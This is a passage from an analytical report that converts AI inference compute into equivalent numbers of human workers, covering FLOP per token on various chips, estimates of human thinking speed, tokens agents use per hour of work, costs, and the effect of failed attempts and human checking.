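The corrected figure gives two very different utilizations, depending on which tokens one counts. With eight prompt tokens for each one it writes, the model processes nine tokens at 64 billion FLOP each, leaving attention aside:

9 × 64 × 10^9 × 400,000 / (7.2 × 10^17) = 32%

If we count only the tokens the model writes, the result is 3.6%. The 30% figure, which also counts prompt tokens, measures how busy the chips are. The conversion to human-speed workers should use 3.6% if f is the computation for one output token, because the chips also have to process the prompt. Multiplying a cap by 30% and dividing by a token's 2 FLOP per parameter gives about eight times too many output tokens for this workload, and far more than that for one with long prompts.

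Published speeds can mislead in the same way. SemiAnalysis reports 16,586 tokens per second per GB300 chip for GLM 5.3, in a test that replays real coding sessions. That is about three times the output per chip in Epoch AI's model of the GB200 rack. But the server reads most of each request from its cache instead of recomputing it, and the count probably includes those cached tokens, which require almost no computation.

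High utilization can also be a sign of waste. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight Nvidia B300 chips with 512 active coding sessions. When the server could keep caches only in the chips' memory, 60% of its prefill work was spent reprocessing text from earlier in the same session. After the companies added shared storage for the caches, the same chips generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Their peak FLOP/s didn't change, but the number of operations per useful token must have fallen a great deal.

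### What the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI used its rack model to estimate how many tokens per second the world could produce. It assumed that all of the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6 in full racks, with every user getting at least 35 tokens per second. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity in FLOP/s. The results depend heavily on prompt length.

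| Prompt and answer | Output tokens per second, all chips | Peak FLOP/s at 4 bits per output token per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | 2 × 10^12 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 tokens | 6 billion | 7 × 10^12 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 tokens | 500 million | 8 × 10^13 |

The last column divides the combined peak of the 48,000 racks, about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, by their output. With a prompt 16 times as long, each output token takes 40 times as much computation, because the model has more prompt tokens to process and each one requires more attention computation.

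For comparison, Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, a count that very likely includes prompts. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the model has to read all 128,000 tokens for an answer of 1,000. A coding agent usually adds a little to a long conversation and sends it back, and SemiAnalysis describes the overlap between successive requests as extremely high. If the server had 95% of the prompt in its cache, it would process only a twentieth as many prompt tokens. The total savings would be smaller, because the chips still have to read the whole cache for every token they write.

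### Newer chips do more with the same FLOP/s

Li's Inference Performance Index, developed at Epoch AI, compares chips by their estimated output on fixed workloads. According to Nexithon Technologies, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agents, but only 2.5 times its FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The GB300 therefore produces about ten times as much per unit of peak FLOP/s. Part of this difference comes from how Nvidia connects the chips. A GB300 in a group of 72 has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon.

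Nvidia's results on another benchmark show an even larger gap. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 simultaneous agents and an H200 supported 1.4. The GB300 therefore supported 41 times as many agents, with the same 2.5-fold advantage in FLOP/s.

The advantage also seems to grow with the size of the model. In tests with coding agents, NVIDIA found that GB300 racks produced up to 15 times as much per megawatt as eight-chip H200 machines on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3. The gap is probably larger on Kimi K3 because its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory on eight H200s. These are a vendor's best cases, and they measure output per megawatt rather than per FLOP/s, but they still support the index's finding that peak FLOP/s is a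 poor guide to how many agents a machine can run. Under a cap on peak capacity, a developer with GB300s could run about ten times as many agents as one with H100s.

### A range for peak FLOP/s per token

Aguirre suggests counting at 16-bit precision, so the estimates all need to be in 16-bit FLOP/s. GB200 and GB300 racks both have a 16-bit peak of about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is a quarter of the GB200's 4-bit peak and a sixth of the GB300's. The 48,000 racks in Epoch AI's model have a combined 16-bit peak of about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

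OpenAI's operations provide a check that doesn't require guessing model size or utilization. Epoch AI used the number and length of messages to estimate that GPT-5 generated about 20 trillion tokens per day in 2025, or 230 million per second. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, with a peak of 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing this peak by the tokens per second gives 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s of capacity for each token per second. The weak point is Epoch AI's assumption that messages average 4,000 tokens.

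| Setting | Peak FLOP/s at 16 bits per output token per second |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200s and GB300s, 8,000-token prompts | 4 × 10^11 |
| The same, 25,000-token prompts | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000-token prompts, nothing cached | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| Llama 405B on eight H200s, 2,048-token prompts | 2 × 10^13 |
| Llama 405B on eight H200s, 32,768-token prompts | 3.5 × 10^13 |

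The lowest figure requires short prompts, full batches, the newest chips and a model that is probably several times smaller than the best closed ones. For a frontier model, 10^12 FLOP per token is a more realistic minimum. The highest figures come from a server that caches nothing and from a dense model on older chips, a combination an operator under a cap would avoid. A larger model with long contexts could still use about that much computation per token, even on a well-run server.

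A defensible range is therefore 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of 16-bit peak capacity for each output token per second, with 5 × 10^12 as a middle value. The middle value corresponds to a model with 125 billion active parameters running at 5% utilization. At that value, one H100 equivalent writes about 200 tokens per second. Agents that run on actual H100s, or much faster than 35 tokens per second, could need more than the top of the range.

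## How fast people think, measured in tokens

An H100 equivalent that writes 200 tokens per second produces as many tokens as about 29 people if a person thinks at 7 tokens per second, or about 15 people at 13 tokens per second. Both thinking rates appear in published estimates. Nobody can count thoughts directly, so these estimates usually rely on how fast people speak, read or talk to themselves.

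Comparing the speeds of chips and brain cells doesn't show how much faster AI thinks than people do. Synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second and a chip's clock ticks about a billion times, so some people conclude that AI thinks millions of times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this is wrong. A typical language model performs about 200 matrix multiplications for each token, one after another, and each takes at least 100 microseconds if the chip is to run near its peak. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second in a single stream. Newer machines are faster (the Vera Rubin rack in the MLCommons results reached 161 tokens per second), but still far below a million times human speed.

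### Speaking, typing, reading and inner speech

At three quarters of a word per token, dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) collected rates of human speech, reading and listening to compare with the speed of language models. He cites the psychologists Rayner and Clifton, who put normal speech at 120 to 200 words per minute and skilled silent reading at 250 to 350. Listeners can follow recordings at twice the normal speed or more, so he puts listening at about 400 words per minute.

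Estimating reading speed from eye movements gives a somewhat higher figure, presumably because the calculation ignores rereading. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that a reader's eyes rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in 7 to 9 letters. At five letters per word, that is 340 to 540 words per minute. Speed readers reach 700 but understand less.

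Zheng and Meister put typing at 120 words per minute, the speed of an advanced typist copying a manuscript. People type much more slowly when they have to work out what to say. An analyst who writes 2,000 words in a working day would produce about 2,700 tokens, a ninetieth of the 240,000 that Epoch AI assigns to eight hours of thought. People think far more than they put into words for others, which is why Epoch AI doesn't count the words they say or write.

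The usual figure for the speed of thought is 380 words per minute, which Steinhardt takes from Korba's study of inner speech. This is the rate at which words pass through a person's mind, often as fragments. Korba also estimated that the same thoughts, expressed in full sentences, would come to about 4,200 words per minute. Steinhardt chose 380 because reading, listening and fragmentary inner speech all fall at roughly 300 to 400 words per minute. Experimenters can't hear inner speech, so estimates of its speed are much less certain than those for speech or typing.

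Epoch AI also uses 380, and gets its daily figure of 240,000 tokens by assuming that a worker thinks in words at this pace all day. If the worker did so only half the time, the figure would be 120,000 tokens, and the same AI output would match twice as many workers.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses the highest of the common rates. Dean equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks 10 words per second, or 600 per minute.

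The last column of the table shows how many people a cluster would keep pace with if it wrote 100,000 tokens per second.

| Activity or estimate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | People matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing from a manuscript | 120 | 2.7 | 38,000 |
| Speaking | 160 | 3.6 | 28,000 |
| Silent reading | 300 | 6.7 | 15,000 |
| Listening to sped-up speech | 400 | 8.9 | 11,000 |
| Inner speech, in fragments | 380 | 8.4 | 12,000 |
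| Inner speech, as full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 1,100 |
| Aguirre's rate for thought | 315 | 7 | 14,000 |
| Epoch AI's rate for thought | 380 | 8.4 | 12,000 |
| Dean's rate for thought | 600 | 13 | 7,500 |

Switching from Aguirre's rate to Dean's cuts the headcount by a factor of 1.9, which is small compared with the factor of 30 between the low and high estimates of the hardware capacity needed per token. The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain. Steinhardt suspects that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word would be more realistic, which would raise the token rate for 380 words per minute to between 9.5 and 12.7 tokens per second.

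### Ten bits per second

Words may be a poor unit for thought, since people also recognize faces and plan routes without describing them. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister use bits instead. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They conclude that people take in information, think and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

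Their measure is the uncertainty that a person's choices resolve each second:

information per second = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do in the next second. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Subtracting H(A|C) from H(A) removes variation that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. If the person makes no mistakes, H(A|C) is zero.

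An advanced typist strikes about 10 keys per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

The method also works for tasks without words. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in 65 bits. In a record blindfolded solve, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards gives 17.7 bits per second, and the record for a string of binary digits gives 4.9.

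These tasks all involve perceiving something or moving the hands, which might be what slows people down. Zheng and Meister therefore also consider the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the first player is choosing from about a million things (20 bits) in a few seconds. That again comes to 10 bits per second or less, even though the player only has to think.

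Scientific American gives a range of about 5 to 20 bits per second for the measurements. Zheng and Meister's table includes higher rates of 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognizing drawings of objects. They say the speech figure is too high because it doesn't fully account for how predictable language is. Even so, 10 bits per second is a round number for results that vary by a factor of ten.

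At 1 bit per letter, a token of three quarters of a word carries about 3.75 bits, so 10 bits per second is 2.7 tokens per second. This is the typist's speed in other units, so the typing and reading figures add no evidence beyond the word counts in the table above. The figures for the cube, the cards and the binary digits are independent evidence, and they correspond to 1.3 to 4.7 tokens per second, roughly the pace of typing and speech.

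The estimate leaves out much of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). But an AI that drafts contracts doesn't need to walk, so the information processed in walking has little bearing on a count of human-speed workers.

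A fast inner stream of plans or ideas would matter much more. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that existing estimates come from behavior, so they don't rule out such a stream, and calls its size an empirical question. Jiang doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster than behavior, because the brain evolved to control a body and had to work at the body's speed.

Zheng and Meister are more skeptical. They note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining many at once would be a huge advantage. They think people could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistake this for having them all at once, which makes their inner life feel richer than anything they can express.

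### Condensed and wordless thought

Korba's two figures for inner speech differ by a factor of 11 because people talking to themselves leave out most of what they mean. Someone who hears rain may think only "window" but mean that the bedroom window is open and the carpet is getting wet.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much inner speech omits. According to *The Brain Differentially Prepares Inner and Overt Speech Production*, Vygotsky thought inner speech was completely different from speech aloud, while Watson thought it differed mainly in degree, such as in loudness. Oppenheim and Dell later proposed that people choose the same words silently but leave out some of the sounds. They cited evidence that slips replacing one sound with another, such as "leef" for "reef", don't occur in inner speech. Other studies found that inner speech does include those sounds.

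Condensing inner speech would lower its token count only if it removed whole words rather than just sounds. The review *Inner Speech* describes a proposal that people switch between condensed and expanded inner speech depending on their mental and emotional state. If so, no single token rate applies to a whole working day.

When people have to say every word silently, they seem to go at about the pace of speech. In the three experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, participants counted aloud and in their heads. Those who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in silence, and only one experiment found that people got further silently than aloud in the same time. But counting is hard to abbreviate, so these experiments don't measure how fast condensed thought is.

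*The ConDialInt Model* treats condensation as one of three dimensions along which inner speech varies. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes the most condensed form as "thinking in pure meaning", with no sounds or grammar. Some researchers want to drop the condensation dimension because they believe experimenters can't manipulate or measure it. If they are right, experiments can't settle whether 380 or 4,200 words per minute is the better figure to compare with an AI that writes in full sentences.

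The larger number is probably too high. At 5 bits per word, 4,200 words per minute would carry 350 bits per second, 35 times Zheng and Meister's estimate. Most of the added words presumably spell out what the thinker already knows. Jiang makes a similar point about conversation, where a short sentence can convey a lot because both speakers know the situation.

Some thinking involves no words, so a token count is a poor measure of it. In the 5.5 seconds that the record holder spent studying the cube, an AI writing 7 tokens per second would produce 38 tokens, too few to name the colors of all 54 squares. But the AI doesn't have to write everything down either. A large model performs hundreds of billions of operations for each token, and most of what it computes never appears in the text.

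### Whether 7 tokens per second keeps up with a person

An AI that writes 7 tokens per second produces text about as fast as a skilled reader can read, and about twice as fast as people talk. *Why we need more compute for inference* uses a similar speed, about 6 tokens per second, for people reading AI output.

The AI may still think faster or slower than a person, depending on the standard. If its text is as dense as ordinary English, it carries 26 bits per second, 2.6 times Zheng and Meister's figure for people. But the AI is 13 times slower than inner speech written out as full sentences. Switching between these standards changes the result by a factor of about 35, far more than switching among the rates that Aguirre, Epoch AI and Dean use.

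The AI's words may also be worth more or less than a person's. Steinhardt found 2023 models verbose, so each of their words conveyed less than a person's. He thought training could fix this but wasn't sure a model could ever be as concise as human inner speech. On the other hand, some of what a model writes is finished code or an argument with references, which a person would take much longer to produce than to read.

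A count of worker equivalents can avoid most of these problems because the formula uses the human pace, r, only in the product r × m. The token multiplier, m, is the AI's tokens for a task divided by the person's, so doubling r halves m and leaves the product unchanged. The product equals the AI's tokens divided by the seconds a person needs for the same task, and researchers can measure both without knowing how fast people think.

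## How many tokens an AI needs to do a person's work

The number of human workers an AI system can match depends on how many tokens it uses for a task that takes a person a known time. Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) writes 200,000 tokens to do a job that takes a person an hour. It must write about 56 tokens per second to match that person's speed. Researchers have measured token use mainly for programming, and their figures vary by more than a factor of ten, partly because most of the tokens an agent uses are text it has already read.

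### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its models could already do. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI assigned 480,000 of them to inference. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so at a utilization of around 12% these chips perform 10^25 useful operations a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. (Epoch AI rounds the lower figure to 10 trillion.)

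Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at its rate of growth would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens. Customers who connect their own software to the model might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

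It then converted the tokens into workers in two ways. The first divides 19 trillion tokens a day by the 240,000 that a person would think in an eight-hour day, which gives about 80 million workers if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. The second uses software tasks from METR, a research group that times skilled people and AI agents on the same work. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same daily supply would provide 2.4 to 24 million workers. A person would think about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so the token multiplier for these tasks is between 3 and 33.

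Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so it is a fair summary of that evidence, although the interval also allows for tasks on which GPT-5 needs few tokens. (The article's mistaken "500×" gap from its brain-based count would fit an estimate of 50 million, perhaps from an earlier draft.)

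An "hour-long task" is one that takes a newcomer an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR times know about as much about the project as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who knows the code might finish the same task in 20 minutes, in which case GPT-5 would need three times as many tokens as the estimate assumes to replace an hour of that person's time.

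### Tokens that agents write and tokens they reread

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent sends it the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent has sent about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and 20 million after 200, so doubling the length of the job quadruples the input. An eight-hour task can therefore take far more than eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, unless the agent shortens the conversation along the way.

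Bai, Huang and colleagues (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026) ran agents with eight models on 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, mostly because they kept feeding the same text back to the model. At the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (*The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 2026) found that the median request from a coding agent sends the model about 400 times as many tokens as the model returns.

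*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) includes an unusually complete account of one such job. Over eight days, agents built the study's software, ran its experiments and revised the analysis. They wrote 3.8 million tokens and read 1.66 billion, and 97% of the tokens they read came from a cache. They wrote 475,000 tokens a day, about as many as two people would think in eight hours. Including everything the model reread, the total was 208 million tokens a day, equivalent to 865 people.

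Companies' total token counts can be just as misleading. SemiAnalysis reports using almost 5 billion tokens per employee per month. That is around 240 million per working day, equivalent to the thinking of a thousand people. But the firm spends only about 30% as much on tokens as on pay, and each analyst is unlikely to get the help of a thousand people for that amount.

When converting a cap, m should count only the tokens a model writes. The range of 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of peak capacity per written token already includes the compute for reading prompts, so adding input tokens to m would count that compute twice. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't separate written tokens from read ones, and it treats all the tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks as output, although agents normally read far more than they write.

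For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes an average of 29 million tokens read and 499,000 written in each eight-hour AI run. That is 3.6 million read and 62,000 written per hour. The reading rate is well above Epoch AI's range and the writing rate is below it, so it matters a lot which tokens are counted. The human experts also had eight hours, but the AI did not necessarily do as well in that time, so 62,000 is only a rough guide to what it takes to match an expert.

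Operators still pay for cached text, but at a reduced price. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), a study of coding agents that improve programs over many rounds, only 13 million of about 186 million tokens were new material, and the rest was cached. Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens that Claude Opus 5.5 writes, $4 per million new tokens that it reads and $0.20 per million that it reads from the cache. At these rates, and counting text stored in the cache as ordinary input, the eight-day job would have cost about $590. Cached text would have made up 54% of the bill, new input 33% and writing 13%.

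The agents in that job sent an average of about 460,000 tokens per step. At that length, attention in a model with Kimi K2.6's dimensions would take at least 14 times as many operations as the weights. Long agent sessions therefore probably fall in the upper part of the range for capacity per written token.

### Variation between runs, models and people

Token use also varies between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem. The highest token count for a problem was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest. Accuracy was highest at intermediate token counts. In the runs that used the most tokens, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly without getting closer to a solution.

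Some models also use far fewer tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models' ranking by token use was much the same on the problems that all of them solved. A cap that allowed a million workers with one model might allow several million with another that is no larger or more capable.

How long a task takes a person only weakly predicts how many tokens an agent will need. Among problems that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Averages over many tasks are more reliable, but they depend on which tasks the researchers chose.

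Agarwal and colleagues found an even weaker link between tokens and output. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they submitted only about 10% more code changes. Among weeks with similar numbers of changes, users at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

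The additional tokens may still have been useful. Counts of code changes leave out design and review, and in a company survey, nearly nine in ten evaluations of an agent by technical staff mentioned work other than coding. The engineers also chose when to use agents, so the result is a correlation. But it is a good reason not to estimate a company's AI workforce by dividing its token use by a fixed number. People presumably give agents the most useful jobs first, so each additional billion tokens may accomplish less.

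### What an hour of agent work costs

Dollar figures avoid the problem of adding up different kinds of tokens, because prices roughly reflect what each kind costs to process. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the programmer.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* shows that what a model costs per hour of human work depends on how close the task is to the limit of the model's ability. Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of task an agent can do against its budget. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 per hour at its limit.

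These figures are probably too high for OpenAI's models. METR had only approximate prices for them, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. His method also divides an agent's whole budget by the length of task it completes in half its attempts, but most successful attempts may use much less. The rise near the limit is still plausible, because an agent that barely manages a task will make more false starts.

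METR (2026) describes this problem with two curves, which show the quality of work a person and an agent reach at each level of spending. The ratio of their costs is the same at every level of quality only if one curve is a copy of the other stretched along the spending axis. In practice, agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, because the quality of agents' work levels off sooner. The token multiplier therefore rises with the quality required, and becomes infinite at a level the agent can't reach with any number of tokens.

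METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder describes the first results, from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, as underwhelming. Newer models may do better.

The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that in 2026 the programmer Peter Steinberger's three-person team ran about 100 coding agents, mostly on GPT-5.5. If they all ran day and night, the $1.3 million monthly bill works out to $18 an hour for each agent. Written tokens cost $30 per million. If they made up 13% of the bill, as in the eight-day job, each agent wrote about 80,000 tokens an hour. This is close to the RE-Bench figure, but the team had little reason to economize because OpenAI employs Steinberger and covered the cost.

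OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile now use more than $7,000. The top tenth therefore average at least $7,000 and the next four tenths at least $600, so the overall average is at least $940. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which makes the average at least $300 per agent-workday, or $38 an hour.

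However, METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If an agent does four hours of human work in one hour, $38 per agent-hour works out to about $10 per hour of human work, which is at the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025.

Spending can also rise quickly without a similar rise in work done. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's median spending was only about $150 a day in June and suggests that it jumped because staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers may have started using a more expensive model, given agents harder tasks or run more of them at once. These changes would affect the number of worker equivalents differently, and the spending figure doesn't show which of them happened.

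### Failed attempts and supervision

An operator pays for failed attempts too. METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $10 and works half the time, a finished task costs $20 on average.

That assumes failures cost as much as successes, but they often cost more. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems, by less than 500,000 for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2, probably because they couldn't tell when to give up. With separate costs for the two outcomes, the formula becomes:

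tokens per finished task = tokens per success + tokens per failure × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and (1 − p) / p is the average number of failures before a success.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours. An agent writes 320,000 tokens when it succeeds, or 80,000 per hour of human work, and 480,000 when it fails. A person spends 20 minutes checking each attempt. The last column shows the tokens divided by the human time saved, after subtracting checking time.

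| Chance of success | Tokens per finished task | Time spent checking | Tokens per hour of human work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 370,000 | 22 minutes | 100,000 |
| 50% | 800,000 | 40 minutes | 240,000 |
| 25% | 1.8 million | 80 minutes | 660,000 |
| 10% | 4.6 million | 200 minutes | 7 million |

At a 50% success rate, an AI needs three times the 80,000 tokens per hour that one would measure from successful attempts alone. At success rates below about 8%, checking the AI's work takes longer than doing the task by hand.

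The table overstates how often retries succeed because it uses the same success rate for every attempt. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, the first attempt at a task works half the time, but a second attempt at a failed task works only 17% of the time, because GPT-5 can't do most of the tasks it fails the first time.

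Supervision takes people's time, which a limit on computation doesn't restrict. At a 50% success rate, the person in the example spends 40 minutes for every four hours of finished work. At that rate, 7 million digital workers would need about 1.2 million people to check their work. An operator could have other AIs do most of the checking, but they would use tokens too and would miss some errors.

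AI agents still often need human help with long tasks. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose from January to July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures exclude sessions where it was uncertain.

Even so, demand for long tasks is growing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May about a quarter of individual users had given its coding agent at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. This counts requests whether or not the agent succeeded, and a model estimated how long the tasks would take a person.

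A reasonable range is 30,000 to 1 million written tokens per finished hour of human work, with 200,000 as a middle value. The middle value is roughly triple the 60,000 to 80,000 tokens per hour from RE-Bench and Steinberger's agents, to allow for failures and checking. The low end would suit a reliable agent that works several times as fast as a person, and the high end would suit a task near the limit of the agent's ability. If a person thinks 30,000 tokens an hour, the multiplier m ranges from 1 to about 33, with a middle value of about 7.

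### Other published counts

Milkweed uses prices to convert human work directly into chip time. In METR's data, models did about 13 hours of human work for $80, or $6 per hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so Milkweed concludes that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor on tasks that models can do. The world had roughly 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people at any moment. Milkweed compares this with 1 billion knowledge workers and puts the AI workforce at about 1% of the total.

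This understates the AI workforce because the chips run around the clock. 8 million AI workers running nonstop do the work of 34 million full-time employees on forty-hour weeks, or about 3% of knowledge workers. The $6 price also includes the AI company's profit. If profit is half the price, an hour of work needs only a quarter of an hour on an H100.

The AI 2027 scenario has far more AI workers per chip. In its compute supplement, Dean expects the leading AI company to have about 15 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 and to use 6% of them, around 1 million, to run AI researchers. According to the summary, this would support a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 50 million human-speed thinkers. But a later table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. At Dean's rate for human thought, that is 32 times human speed, or 19 million human-speed thinkers.

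Dean assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters and special inference chips that read memory twice as fast as an H100 for the same FLOP/s. For a larger model with 10 trillion parameters, he calculates that 1,000 of these chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster copies would write about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

The larger number of copies is possible only if each one works with 20,000 tokens of context. If each used the 460,000 tokens of the eight-day job, the same memory would hold only a twenty-third as many copies. However, Dean's figures also imply that each token of context uses about 36 times as much memory as in Kimi K2.6. Kimi is a smaller model, but the assumptions of short context and high memory use per token may roughly cancel out.

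Other forecasters skip the details of inference and assume that a developer will run a model on the chips that trained it. GPT-4's training took a reported 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If training lasted 100 days, the cluster performed about 2.5 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. At 560 billion FLOP per token, the same rate would produce 4.4 million tokens per second, equivalent to 440,000 people thinking at 10 tokens per second.

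This method needs little data, but it wrongly assumes that chips are used as fully when generating answers as they are in training. It also doesn't specify the multiplier. At a multiplier of 1,000, the 440,000 thinkers do the work of only 440 people.

The table converts the published estimates to the same unit, one person's worth of thinking or work at any moment.

| Estimate | H100 equivalents | People's worth at any moment | H100 equivalents per person |
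|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, human thinking pace | 480,000 | 27 million | 0.02 |
| Epoch AI, METR tasks | 480,000 | 0.8–8 million | 0.06–0.6 |
| Epoch AI, combined | 480,000 | 2.3 million | 0.2 |
| Milkweed | 4 million | 8 million | 0.5 |
| Dean, summary | 1 million | 50 million | 0.02 |
| Dean, table of copies | 1 million | 19 million | 0.05 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the token multiplier. Estimates that set it to 1 give 0.02 to 0.05 of an H100 per person, while those based on tasks give 0.06 to 0.6. The middle value of 200,000 tokens per hour gives 0.28, if one H100 equivalent writes about 200 tokens per second. Epoch AI's combined estimate and Milkweed's are both within a factor of two of this, although they are not fully independent because they share some of METR's data. Dean's lower figures may be right for his scenario, since he describes superintelligent researchers who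 might need fewer tokens than a person would.

### Uneven skills

People often object that a figure like 7 million workers implies a workforce that could staff any office, when the AI can do only part of what people do. METR expects the length of tasks that models can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The tasks METR tests models on are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

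Epoch AI accepts that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. It replies that the estimate covers only tasks AI can already do and will become more meaningful as AI learns to do more. The estimate would then be a lower bound on AI's economic impact, because AI would also do things that no person can. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies of an AI could share what they learn on the job, which might help them quickly acquire the skills they lack.

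The reply works for a company that can choose which tasks to give its AI workers, but it works less well for a whole job, because the parts that AI can't do delay the rest. If people must still do a fifth of a project and AI does the remainder instantly, the project goes only five times as fast, whether there are a thousand AI workers or 7 million. OpenAI's researchers, who have some of the best models and use them heavily, still give agents very little of their high-level planning.

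The conversion rate also depends on the task. METR's figures come mainly from software, so the worker count based on them is effectively a count of programmers.

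## Estimates from the computing power of the human brain

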